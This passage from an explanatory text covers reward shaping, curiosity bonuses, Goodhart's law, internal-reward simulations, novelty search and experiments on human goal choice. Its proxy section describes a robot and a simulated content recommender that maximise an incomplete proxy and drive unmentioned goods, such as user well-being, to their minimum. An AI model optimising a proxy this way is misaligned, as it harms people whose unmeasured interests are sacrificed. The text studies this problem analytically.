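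Their solution to the television problem follows the same logic. They gave each room a fixed score for unfamiliarity, used as an ordinary potential, and added a second potential for the best accuracy the program's predictions had reached on a fixed set of examples. Watching television can't improve that accuracy for long, so the second potential in effect rewards *learning progress*, the rate at which the program is getting better at predicting, rather than surprise itself. With both potentials, the program found the real reward sooner than it did with no bonus and didn't get stuck at the television.

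Montezuma's Revenge is harder to explore than eight rooms or a valley. Rewards in this video game are so rare that a program may need a curiosity bonus to find any. Forbes and colleagues used the game to test several earlier methods of making curiosity bonuses safe, and none did better than a plain, unsafe bonus. Some of these methods subtract all the bonuses at the end of an episode, which leaves the best policy unchanged but makes it harder to learn in a long game. Forbes and colleagues got better results by adjusting a bonus only when it would change which action looked best. That check relies on the program's own estimates of each action's value, which may be poor early in training.

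### Measuring only part of what matters

So far the objective reward has been correct, and the danger has come from what the designer added to it. But designers often can't write down everything they care about, so they measure a proxy. According to *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this law to economists' models of employers who can't fully observe their employees' work and reward the parts they can measure.

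Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved one version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world contains $L$ goods, and a person always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and more of any good uses more of them. Each good has a lowest possible level. The person gives a robot a proxy that mentions only some of the goods and increases with each of them, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

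If this process converges, every unmentioned good ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the robot could take a little more from it, spend the resources on a mentioned good and raise the proxy further.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two goods. Suppose they are the quantity $x$ and the quality $y$ of a university department's papers, on scales where the department cares about the total, $x+y$. Its resources limit it to combinations with

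$$2^x+2^y\le20.$$

The agent does best by setting quantity and quality both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If it starts with 3 of each, a total of 6, and then maximises quantity alone, the result depends on how low quality can go. In Neth's example, the lowest level is 0.

| Lowest possible quality | Final quantity | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
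| −20 | 4.32 | −15.68 |

Cutting quality from 0 to −5 frees only enough resources to raise quantity by 0.07, but an agent that counts only quantity will do it anyway.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which losses like these have no limit. The condition concerns the set of states that resources allow and that are at least as good as a chosen level of utility, ignoring the minimum levels of the goods. This set must be *compact*, which means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either requires more resources than are available or is worse than the chosen level. If the set is compact for every level of utility, maximising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility below any given level, as long as some unmentioned good can fall far enough. If it is not, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

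One simulation modelled a system that recommends online content and has four goods to balance: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two goods the proxy included, the system eventually made things worse overall than at the start.

### What the theorem leaves out

Neth objects that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if an unmentioned good can fall far enough. If the department starts with quantity and quality both at 2, and quality can't go below 0, maximising quantity raises the total from 4 to 4.25.

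The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Suppose the department's utility is $1/(1+e^{-(x+y)})$, which ranks outcomes in the same order as $x+y$ but never falls below zero. The condition fails for this function, yet maximising quantity still leads to the same papers, and the department likes them no better than before.

Neth therefore proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best possible states all keep some unmentioned good above its lowest level. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned good is above its lowest level now, and reducing it to that level would make things worse than they are now, whatever one gained in exchange. Maximising the proxy then leaves things worse than doing nothing would. In the example, where quality can fall to 0, Actual Balance holds for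 the department that starts with 3 of each and fails for the one that starts with 2.

Actual Balance separates the cases correctly, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. The earlier result already shows that the unmentioned goods will fall to their minimum, and the condition adds that this would be worse than the present. Still, it gives the department a question it can ask without a complete utility function, which is whether any number of worthless papers could make up for having no good ones.

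A proxy can also be worth using despite its faults, because working out what one really wants takes effort. If the department starts with 2 of each, maximising quantity leaves it 2.39 points short of the best possible result, so it should still use the proxy if measuring quality properly would take more than 2.39 points' worth of effort. If it starts with 3 of each, maximising quantity is worse than doing nothing, and it should leave things as they are if measuring quality properly would take more than 0.64 points' worth of effort.

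### Changing the measure or stopping early

One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is to make the robot leave every unmentioned good unchanged. Then any true improvement in the measured goods is an improvement overall, as in the first row of the table, where quality can't fall below 3. This is difficult because the robot has to be told to preserve goods that its instructions don't mention.

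Another approach is to keep changing the proxy. At each stage, the person tells the robot to increase the goods that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. With a quantity of 3 and a quality of 2, a small increase in quality takes half the resources of the same increase in quantity, so the department should reward quality for a while and then check again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to steady improvement if the robot moves slowly enough between checks and never sacrifices an unmentioned good without gaining anything in return. If the robot might make such sacrifices, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately.

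Neth replies that someone who could measure each good and how much it currently matters would hardly need a proxy. A more modest version is to pursue the best available proxy until things seem to be getting worse overall, then stop and look for a better one. Hugo did roughly this when he gave up his notebook. This approach requires only a sense of whether life is improving, but that sense can mislead, because the damage may come late or have a cause other than the proxy.

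### Agents that do not fit the model

These theorems describe an agent that maximises its score, but a satisficer stops earlier. If the department starts with quantity and quality both at 3 and aims for a quantity of 3.5, it can get there without reducing quality, and its total rises to 6.5. If it insists on a quantity of 4, quality has to fall to 2 and the total is back at 6. Many real agents also run out of time or ability long before they reach a maximum, and the proofs don't show how soon the losses begin. The proofs also can't establish that a trained program is trying to maximise the score its designer chose, which takes experiments, or how often proxies fail in practice, which takes observation of organisations and AI systems.

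Real proxies can also differ from the ones in the model by being things that usually accompany the good. A school might count the books in children's homes because children with more books tend to read better, but handing out books could raise the count without improving anyone's reading. Neth shows that the result about unmentioned goods still applies to such cases, but the model contains no probabilities, so it doesn't represent how strong the connection was or how quickly it will stop holding.

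The most important assumption is that every good competes for the same resources. But some goods help to produce others, so an agent has a reason to protect a good its proxy leaves out if that good helps to produce one the proxy measures. A walker who counts only steps can walk on a bad knee for a while, but the count will fall once the knee gives out, whereas neglecting friends won't lower it.

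## Computer simulations of limited agents with different goals

A designer may do better by giving an agent a goal that differs from the designer's own, even if the designer can measure everything that matters. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) simulated birds whose designer wanted them to eat as many worms as possible, and tested whether this should also be the birds' only goal.

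### Birds that cannot plan far enough

Each bird lives in a grid of nine squares that forms three parallel corridors. The corridors open onto each other at the left and end in a wall at the right. A worm lies at one of the three closed ends, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at one of the other two. The bird can see the worm from anywhere, and it learns from experience where each move leads.

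The bird chooses each move by checking every sequence of moves up to a fixed length. It sometimes has to look eight steps ahead to find a sequence that ends in a meal. If it can't look that far and wants only worms, every move seems equally good, so it picks one at random and wanders back and forth in the corridor.

Sorg and colleagues gave the birds an internal reward with two parts, one for eating and one for doing something the bird had not done recently in the same square. If it last took that action $c$ steps ago, the bonus is

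$$1-\frac1c.$$

A bird gets no reward for repeating an action immediately and a reward of 0.9 for repeating it after ten steps. A bird that can't plan a path to a worm therefore keeps moving through the corridors until it can. For each planning depth, the researchers simulated birds with many different weights on the two parts of the reward and kept the weights that led birds to eat the most.

The bonus made no difference to a bird that didn't plan, because it moved at random regardless of what it wanted. It also made no difference to a bird that could look eight or more steps ahead, because that bird already did as well as possible by wanting only worms. The birds in between gained a lot. Some ate as much as birds that wanted only worms and could look two or more steps further ahead.

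Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a goal different from its designer's. This matches Samuelson and Swinkels' result that an animal with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by caring only about offspring. The conjecture also suggests that a good internal reward can stop suiting an agent when someone improves the agent, even if nothing else has changed.

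### Food that the bird cannot see

In a second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could see a worm only when standing on it. It also could not remember which corridors it had checked since its last meal. The researchers compared it with a bird that acted at random and with an unbounded bird that kept track of where the worm might still be.

| Bird | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
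|---|---|---|
| Wants only worms | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded | 0.1153 | 8.7 |

The last figure is easy to check by hand. After eating in the middle corridor, an unbounded bird needs six steps if the worm is in the first corridor it tries and twelve if it is in the other, an average of nine. After eating in an outer corridor, it should try the middle one next, and it needs six or eleven steps, an average of 8.5. The last meal is equally likely to have been in any corridor, so the overall average is 8⅔ steps per worm.

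It's more surprising that the bird that wanted only worms did so much worse than one acting at random. Once it has found food at the end of a corridor, it predicts that food will sometimes reappear there. But a new worm never appears where the bird has just eaten, so the bird can wait there forever, while one acting at random wanders off. Better planning doesn't help, because the bird plans with a false picture of the world.

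The best internal reward gave the bird 0.147 points for eating a worm and 0.89 for an action it hadn't taken in its current square for ten steps. A bird with this reward valued variety much more than food, yet it ate thousands of times as many worms as the bird that valued only food. A potential-based bonus could not have helped the food-only bird, because it would have left that bird's choices unchanged.

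The best goal for an agent depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. In another of Sorg and colleagues' worlds, the shortest route to the food led through a dark room where the bird couldn't tell two squares apart. Birds rewarded only for food kept going in and coming out on the same side, expecting that they would sometimes come out on the other. The best internal reward penalised the bird for visiting places where its predictions had been poor and added a small, fading bonus for actions it had rarely tried. Without the bonus, a new bird might have avoided everything, because its predictions were poor everywhere at first. With both, the bird learned to walk round the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 for a bird rewarded only for food. The best possible bird that avoided the room would have eaten 0.0903.

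So a bird with a bad memory needed a reward for variety, while a bird with a bad sensor needed something close to the opposite of the curiosity bonus that trapped programs in front of the television. Sorg and colleagues built these worlds to expose each weakness, so the results don't show how often a different goal would help elsewhere. They also tried a standard test that they hadn't designed, in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. Rewarding the arm for the height of its tip helped at every setting except the one where the program's picture of the arm was coarsest.

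### Playing with empty boxes

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues asked what rewards natural selection would favour if it could choose among thousands. Their agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the four corners. The boxes change corners only between lives. To eat, the agent has to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escapes. At each step, an open box has a one in ten chance of closing, which refills it with food. Fitness is the number of meals in a lifetime.

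In the harder version, an agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000. The researchers tried 54,000 ways of assigning rewards to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes. These were the best:

| Situation | Best internal reward |
|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.50 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.30 |
| Hungry, a box half open | −0.01 |
| Hungry, otherwise | −0.05 |

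Opening an empty box was thus slightly less unpleasant for a hungry agent than anything else it could do. This difference was enough to make agents spend the first half of their lives running around opening empty boxes. By the time food appeared in the boxes, the agents had already learned how to get to them and open them.

They later ate more than agents whose reward depended only on eating. Those agents mostly stayed beside one box until it closed, while the players ran back and forth between the two. Some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

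Every agent had to open boxes during its life, so selection could produce an inherited reward for opening them, but each agent had to learn for itself which corners its boxes were in. The inherited reward is like the taste for fat in Rayo and Robson's model, except that it makes the agent practise something.

The researchers had tuned this world too, setting the speed at which boxes close so that running between them would work better than waiting at one. If the boxes had closed much faster, waiting would have worked better. And if no food had ever appeared in the second half, the play would have been useless.

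### Who pays for finding the better goal

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the designer's task a general form. Let $G(R)$ be an agent that pursues the reward $R$, let $M$ be its environment, and let $U(h)$ be the designer's score for a history $h$ of everything the agent sees and does. The designer wants

$$R^{*}=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal R}\;E\big[U(h)\mid h\sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\big],$$

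which means the reward, from some set $\mathcal R$ of candidates, that leads the agent to produce the histories the designer values most on average. This is Russell and Subramanian's search for the best program, except that the designer holds the rest of the program fixed and changes only its goal. If the set includes the designer's own reward, the best candidate can't do worse than that reward. This is true by definition, so the simulations are needed to find out whether it does any better, and by how much.

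The search for the best reward can take far more computing than the agent itself ever uses. Testing each of Singh and colleagues' 54,000 rewards for a single life of 20,000 steps would take more than a billion steps, and they tested each one over many lives. The designer does this work, not the agent that ends up with the best reward. In nature, the search happened over generations, as ancestors with worse tastes left fewer offspring.

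The answer can also depend on the agent's circumstances. In one of Sorg's experiments, an agent can eat worms at one corner of a grid or carry them to another corner and use them to catch fish. The designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. But fishing is hard to learn because the agent has to carry a worm all the way without eating it. Even with a helpful reward, learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps.

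Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes of different lengths. For agents that would live between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward made worms very attractive and fish very unpleasant, the reverse of the designer's preferences. Such an agent could learn to fish but wouldn't have time to benefit from it. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward made fish attractive and worms unpleasant, so that the agent wouldn't eat its bait. With the designer's reward, fishing didn't become worthwhile until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps, even after Sorg had shifted all the reward's values up or down by the best amount.

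If a designer expected the agent to run for 25,000 steps and then left it running for a year, the agent would avoid what the designer values most. The designer has to know both what they want and how long the agent will have to provide it. Although the goal contained only three numbers, one for each level of hunger, Sorg's search also covered 39 possible values for each, or 59,319 combinations.

One way to reduce this work is to reuse a reward from a similar world. Sorg and colleagues took the reward from the dark room and gave it to a bird in a world where a giant fan blew it away from the worm. The bird ate 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0335 for one rewarded only for eating worms and 0.0806 for one with a reward tailored to that world. Rounding the reward's weights to simple numbers barely changed the results in either world. This is encouraging, but the two worlds were very similar,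 since in both the bird did best by walking round an obstacle that it couldn't model.

Alternatively, the agent can improve its own reward as it goes along. Sorg's thesis presents a method for this that adds computing in proportion to what the agent already uses at each step. The agent has to do this extra computing itself, and it makes mistakes while its reward is still poor. It also needs to receive the designer's score, so the method wouldn't help an animal whose score is the number of its surviving offspring.

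### Rewarding whatever is new

A designer who can't tell which proximate goals lead to the ultimate one could reward the agent for doing anything it hasn't done before. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried this on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network, a program made of simple connected units, turned each robot's sensor readings into movements. The researchers started with simple networks, let each steer a robot through the maze for a fixed time, and made slightly altered copies of those that scored best.

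In the ordinary version, a robot scored more the closer it ended up to the exit. In the other version, which Lehman and Stanley call *novelty search*, a robot scored more the further it ended up from where other robots had finished. More exactly, its score was its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours, among both the current robots and an archive of earlier ones that had been unusual in their time:

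$$\rho(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Here $x$ is the robot's final position, $\mu_i$ is the final position of its $i$th nearest neighbour, and the distance is squared. The exit doesn't appear in the formula. The researchers checked each robot only to see whether it had reached the exit, so they knew when to stop.

| Maze | Scored by closeness to the exit | Scored by novelty | Scored at random |
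|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, average robots tried | 56,334 | 18,274 | not comparable |
| Medium, runs that succeeded | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard, runs that succeeded | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, several dead ends come close to the exit, while the real route first leads away from it. Robots that moved towards the exit got stuck in a dead end, and robots that started along the real route scored badly and left no copies. Scoring robots by their closeness to the exit worked no better here than giving them random scores. Novelty search also filled the dead ends with robots, but after that, new robots could score well only by going somewhere else.

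This supports Simon's suggestion that people can search guided only by what strikes them as new. But searching this way works only if there isn't too much novelty to find. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could wander off into empty space and always find a new place to stop. Like the television with endless new pictures, the space outside offered novelty without progress. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 runs out of 100. Aiming for the exit did no better, succeeding in 2 runs out of 100, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

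The success of novelty search also depends on what counts as new. In another test, two robots counted as different only if they finished at different distances from the exit. A robot at the start of a promising route could then count as the same as one in a dead end on the other side of the maze, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. But recording each robot's position 200 times during its run, instead of only at the end, hardly affected the results, although it allowed for vastly more kinds of behaviour.

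So the designer still has to know something about the problem. In a maze, it makes sense to vary the robot's final position, because the task is to reach a particular place. Somebody looking for a new medicine or a career would find it much harder to say which differences matter.

Novelty search tested about 35,000 simulated robots on average before it solved the hard maze. Nearly all of them failed, but the failures used up only computing time. Kate can spend one summer working in a hospital and another playing in a band, but she doesn't have time to try 35,000 careers and keep the best. The method therefore suits a population, or a designer with a fast simulator, better than a person who has to live with the results of each attempt.

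### Problems whose early steps pay nothing

Closeness to the exit was a misleading sign of progress in the maze, and many problems give no sign of progress until the last step. People learning to solve a Rubik's Cube can't tell from the cube whether a move has helped, and most beginners make completing one side a subgoal. Experts know that completing a side may bring the cube no closer to the solution, or even take it further away.

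In *Near-Term Liability of Exploitation*, Fang and Levinthal (2009) modelled such problems with simulated organisations that each make ten yes-or-no choices. Of the 1,024 possible combinations, one scores 10 points, another scores 50, and the rest score nothing. At each step an organisation can change one choice or none, and it continues until it reaches one of the two scoring combinations. It then starts again from a different combination.

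The organisations learn by passing credit backwards. When a move leads to a payoff, they raise their estimate of that move. Next time, any move that leads to the position before it also gains some credit, and so on. Positions with no payoff of their own become subgoals because they lead towards one.

After a period of learning, Fang and Levinthal compared two ways of using these estimates. Some organisations always took the move with the highest estimate. Others chose move $a$ in position $s$ with probability

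$$\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}},$$

where $Q$ is the estimated value and $\tau$ controls how much chance enters into the choice. With $\tau$ at 20, the setting they used, a move worth an estimated 40 points is about 2.7 times as likely as one worth an estimated 20. I.e. the organisation leans towards what it believes is best, but often does something else.

After 50 rounds of learning, the organisations that always took the best-looking move reached the higher payoff 73% of the time, compared with 82% for those that chose more loosely. After 150 rounds the gap had shrunk to one percentage point, and from 250 rounds on, always taking the best-looking move worked better.

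The looser organisations kept their advantage when Fang and Levinthal stopped all learning in the final round, so continued learning doesn't explain it. Looseness helped because early beliefs are patchy. An organisation near the lower payoff has usually learned only the way to that one. In positions three steps away from it, beliefs pointed towards the lower payoff nine times out of ten. Yet looser organisations that started there still reached the higher payoff more than 78% of the time, because a few random moves took them to positions where they had learned the way to something better.

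The diner tried the new café to improve later lunches, whereas these organisations benefit from the current attempt itself, even if they learn nothing from it.

The result depends on extra moves not reducing the payoff. A looser organisation that reaches the higher payoff 82% of the time earns 42.8 points per round on average, compared with 39.2 for one that reaches it 73% of the time. If each move lowered the payoff by a tenth of a point, 36 extra moves by the looser organisation would eliminate the difference of 3.6 points. Fang and Levinthal found, as one would expect, that when moves reduce the payoff, taking the best-looking move becomes the better strategy sooner and by a larger margin.

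Organisations with a small budget for wandering did worse than those with none. They tended to use it up halfway between the two payoffs, where their beliefs were poorest, and then had to follow those beliefs strictly. Organisations also did badly with $\tau$ above about 30, because they behaved almost at random and ignored even the good routes they had found.

### Pursuing some of several goals

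The organisations in that model knew what they wanted, but firms often want growth, profit, quality and satisfied customers all at once, and a change that helps one may hurt another. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, simulated organisations with between one and eight goals and 24 yes-or-no decisions. Each option contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 to each goal, and performance on a goal is the average of these contributions across the decisions.

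In each period the organisation considers changing one decision. The managers can't convert one goal into another, so they accept a change only if it improves at least one goal and harms none. Organisations whose decisions didn't affect one another reached an average performance of about 0.66 with one goal and 0.58 with two. With eight goals they stayed at 0.50, where they had started.

A short calculation explains these figures. With one goal, the organisation ends up with the better of two random numbers for each decision, which averages ⅔. With two goals, there is only an even chance that one option is better for both. If so, the organisation ends up with that option and averages ⅔ on each goal. If not, it keeps whatever it started with and averages ½. With $g$ goals, the expected performance is therefore

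$$\frac12+\frac16\left(\frac12\right)^{g-1}.$$

With eight goals, only one decision in 128 has an option that is better in every way, so almost nothing changes.

Ethiraj and Levinthal tried three remedies in simulated organisations whose decisions affected one another. In some, everyone pursued a single goal and ignored the others. In others, each department had its own share of the goals. The rest pursued one goal at a time and switched periodically, as the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu did when it concentrated on quality in the early 1960s and then on costs. Judged by average performance across all the goals, all three remedies did better than pursuing every goal at once.

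With four goals, the remedies worked about equally well. With eight, dividing the goals among departments worked best, because each goal had a department working on it. Switching goals caused a sharp drop each time, as progress on the old goal was partly lost, and switching too often left no time to make progress on any goal.

These remedies are for managers who can't make trade-offs. The same kind of calculation shows how much better they would do if they could. The table gives the average performance over all goals when decisions don't affect one another.

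| Number of goals | Accept only changes that harm none | Pursue one goal and ignore the rest | Add up all the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Ethiraj and Levinthal accept that the problem would be trivial for managers who could add up the goals, and they cite a good deal of psychology to show that people struggle to do this. But the rule their simulated managers follow is stricter than necessary. They describe it as Simon's satisficing, but Simon's satisficer only needs each outcome to meet a set standard, so a firm with quality well above its standard could accept slightly lower quality for much lower costs. The simulated managers can never make that trade, because they treat the current level of every goal as a minimum.

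Ignoring a goal is also unusually safe in this model, because the goals are unrelated on average. An organisation that pursues one of them raises it to 0.67 and leaves the others at about 0.50. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where all goods compete for the same resources, the ignored goods fall to their minimum. When Ethiraj and Levinthal looked separately at the cases in which goals happened to conflict, they found that pursuing a single goal hurt the others and that switching between goals worked better. Focusing on one goal is therefore a reasonable way to start making progress if the others will hold roughly steady without attention, but otherwise it harms whoever depends on them.

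### Keeping a plan while the world changes

All these worlds stayed the same while the agent acted on its plans, apart from an occasional new worm or closing box. Bratman had argued that limited agents need plans that they don't constantly reconsider, which raises the question of how long they should stick to a plan. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in 1991, in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. Their simulated agents moved around a grid and scored points by reaching holes, which appeared and disappeared. *Bold* agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while *cautious* agents reconsidered after every step.

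Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent their time confirming plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents could do better because they stopped heading for holes that had disappeared, but only if planning was fast enough.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a target appears ten moves away from an agent, is worth one point, and may vanish before the agent arrives. A bold agent makes all ten moves regardless. A cautious agent stops after each move to look, and gives up if the target has gone. Whenever an agent arrives or gives up, a new target appears ten moves away. The table shows the average number of points each agent earns in the time it takes to make 1,000 moves.

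| Chance that the target vanishes during a move | Bold | Cautious, a look takes a tenth of a move | Cautious, a look takes a whole move | Gets an alert when the target vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 86 | 45 | 95 |
| 5% | 60 | 66 | 27 | 75 |
| 10% | 35 | 45 | 13 | 54 |

With quick looks, caution becomes worthwhile somewhere between the first and second rows. It is never worthwhile with slow looks, however fast the world changes, because they double the journey time and so give the target twice as long to disappear. In a fast-changing world, an agent that arrives late because it spent time thinking might take its failure as a sign that it should think harder.

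The agent in the last column does best in every row. It is as bold as the first agent except that one event makes it stop, much like the filter override that Bratman and colleagues proposed. It has this advantage only because the alert takes no time and someone knew in advance which event to watch for. If a better target appeared two moves away, the alert would not go off and the agent would walk past the target.

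## Experiments on how people and AI agents choose goals

In the simulations, a programmer decided what each bird, robot or organisation would pursue, but people often decide for themselves what to work on next. Psychologists have begun to study how people make this choice by offering them several goals and recording which ones they pursue.

### Learning progress and expected prediction error

Learning progress, which was a useful curiosity bonus for the program that had to get past a television, may also guide people's choice of goals. The simplest measure of it is the change in a person's success rate between earlier and more recent attempts. Someone who finished 50% of crosswords last month and 70% this month has made 20 percentage points of progress. Progress is close to zero on tasks a person has mastered and on tasks they can't learn, so people who follow it choose tasks they are still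 getting better at.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a related score called *expected prediction error*. Suppose an agent can choose any state $g$ as its goal and gets a reward $R_g$ of 1 for being there and 0 elsewhere. At each step it compares what it gets, including its estimate of what is still to come, with what it expected:

$$\delta_t=R_g(s_t)+\gamma\hat V_g(s_{t+1})-\hat V_g(s_t).$$

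Here $\hat V_g$ is the agent's current estimate of how much discounted reward the goal will bring. The formula is a reward plus a potential-based bonus, with the estimate as the potential, so the estimates in the middle cancel as they did for the cyclist. If the estimates stay fixed in the meantime, the discounted errors add up on average to

$$U_g(s)=V_g(s)-\hat V_g(s),$$

where $V_g$ is the reward the agent would really obtain. Once the agent has chosen a goal, $\hat V_g(s)$ is a constant, and the agent pursues the goal just as efficiently as one that wants only the reward. The two agents differ in which goals they choose.

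In this example, a pianist has three pieces of music. The values in the table are her chances of playing each piece well. The numbers are invented and undiscounted.

| Piece | Attainable value | Current estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A waltz she has mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A sonata she could learn | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A study that needs bigger hands | 0 | 0 | 0 |

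If she chose by attainable value, she would play the waltz every evening. If she chose by expected prediction error, she would play the sonata until she expected to play it well. If she chose by learning progress, she would also play the sonata, but only after she had practised it long enough to notice an improvement.

Gershman also considers an agent that gives some weight to plain value. If the pianist weights the two scores equally, the sonata gets 0.55 and the waltz 0.45, so she learns the sonata. Its score then falls to 0.30, and she goes back to playing the waltz.

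But if she were sure in advance that 0.6 was attainable, she could raise her estimate to 0.6 immediately, and the expected error would disappear. An agent can't expect its own best estimate to be too low, so the proposal needs two sources of information that can conflict, such as an estimate that rises slowly with practice and separate evidence about what practice could achieve.

*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews three possible sources of such evidence: people's own experience, their understanding of how the world works, and other people's choices. The pianist may have learned similar sonatas before, she can check whether her hands span the chords, and she may notice other students learning the same sonata. Any of these could mislead her. Gershman accepts that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm and leaves open whether it can quantitatively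 predict which goals people choose.

Some findings fit the idea. In a gambling experiment by Rutledge and colleagues (2014), which Gershman cites, recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people felt from moment to moment. Gershman also notes that people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing, as one would expect if they were avoiding a bad surprise. Pigeons instead seek information, accepting half as much food in exchange for a light that shows early on whether food is coming. Gershman suggests that they underestimate how good the food will be, so news about it is a pleasant surprise on average. That may be right, but one can use the theory to explain both seeking and avoiding information by changing whether the estimate is assumed to be too high or too low. A stronger test would measure the estimates first and then use them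 to predict the choices.

### Choosing what to learn

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, studied 382 adults who played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right.

In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, and that feature determined the food. In the second family, they differed in two features, but only one determined the food. In the third, the food depended on the combination of both features. In the fourth, the computer picked the food at random, so there was nothing to learn.

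Everyone made 15 required guesses on each family, then 250 free choices. The researchers let 186 people choose however they liked and asked the other 196 to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test at the end.

| Family | Share of choices, free to do as they liked | Share of choices, asked to learn |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 33% | 21% |
| Two features, one relevant | 21% | 19% |
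| Combination of two features | 22% | 23% |
| Random | 23% | 37% |

People who were trying to learn thus spent more than a third of their turns on the one family where there was nothing to learn. Their instructions said only that a monster's appearance *might* predict its food, so they had to discover for themselves that in one family it didn't. Asking people to learn still helped overall. Of the 196 people who were asked, 88 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 in the other group. Among those who fell short, people who had been asked to learn tended to choose tasks that were too hard, while people in the other group tended to choose tasks that were too easy.

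To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues modelled the appeal of each family as

$$U=w_{PC}\,PC+w_{LP}\,LP.$$

$PC$ is the share of correct answers in the player's last 15 guesses about that family, and $LP$ is the change in that share between the earlier and later parts of those guesses. The two weights can differ from person to person. For about 72% of the players who had mastered at least one family, this model fitted better than models with only one of the two terms, after a penalty for the extra weight. People in both groups were sensitive to progress, whether or not they had been told to learn.

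The researchers then compared players who mainly followed progress with players who mainly chose whatever they were getting wrong. In the first group, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% in the second. After about 80 choices, the second group increasingly turned to the random family. The theory predicts this, but the players weren't assigned to these strategies, so quick learners may have had more progress to follow.

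Progress is also hard to measure from 15 guesses. The success rate of a person guessing at random will rise or fall by about 20 percentage points on average between the first seven guesses and the last eight. A longer record would be more reliable, but it would take longer to show that someone had started to learn.

A later study, *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found that people tended to stay with a task while their progress was high and to leave as it fell. They chose the next task partly by how new it was and partly by how much progress they expected. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found that learning progress and novelty also influenced the choices of 102 four-year-olds in a touchscreen game. Combining novelty with learning progress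 may be better than rewarding novelty alone, as novelty search did, because a person who is making progress has a reason to stay with a task.

### Progress that success rates do not show

Someone trying combinations on a lock has a success rate of zero until it opens. By the usual measure they make no progress, but each failure rules out a combination. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) use the term *latent learning progress* for progress that the success rate doesn't show.

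In one experiment, 175 university students played alchemists. On each of 144 turns, a student chose one of six potions and then tried to make it by adding ingredients in the right order. Some potions required two of four ingredients, which allows 12 possible orders, and others required all four, which allows 24. The recipes never changed, so an order that failed once for a potion would always fail for it.

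The researchers measured how much remained to be tried as

$$1-\frac{\text{orders tried}}{\text{possible orders}},$$

and set it to zero once the student had made the potion. At first, an order of four ingredients has a 1 in 24 chance of being right. After 20 different failures only four orders are left, and the next attempt has a 1 in 4 chance. The student's success rate has not changed at all.

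Molinaro and colleagues estimated that a model based on success rates and latent progress best described 63% of the students. A version that also included links between recipes best described another 22%, and a model with ordinary learning progress 12%. On the whole, students preferred potions that they had rarely made and that had few orders left to try. Both conditions matter, because a potion that a student has already solved also has no orders left to try.

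These results are consistent with the monster experiment. The researchers designed the potion game so that early successes would be rare, so there was little ordinary progress to measure. In the monster game, people could guess right half the time by luck, and a rising success rate was a useful sign of progress.

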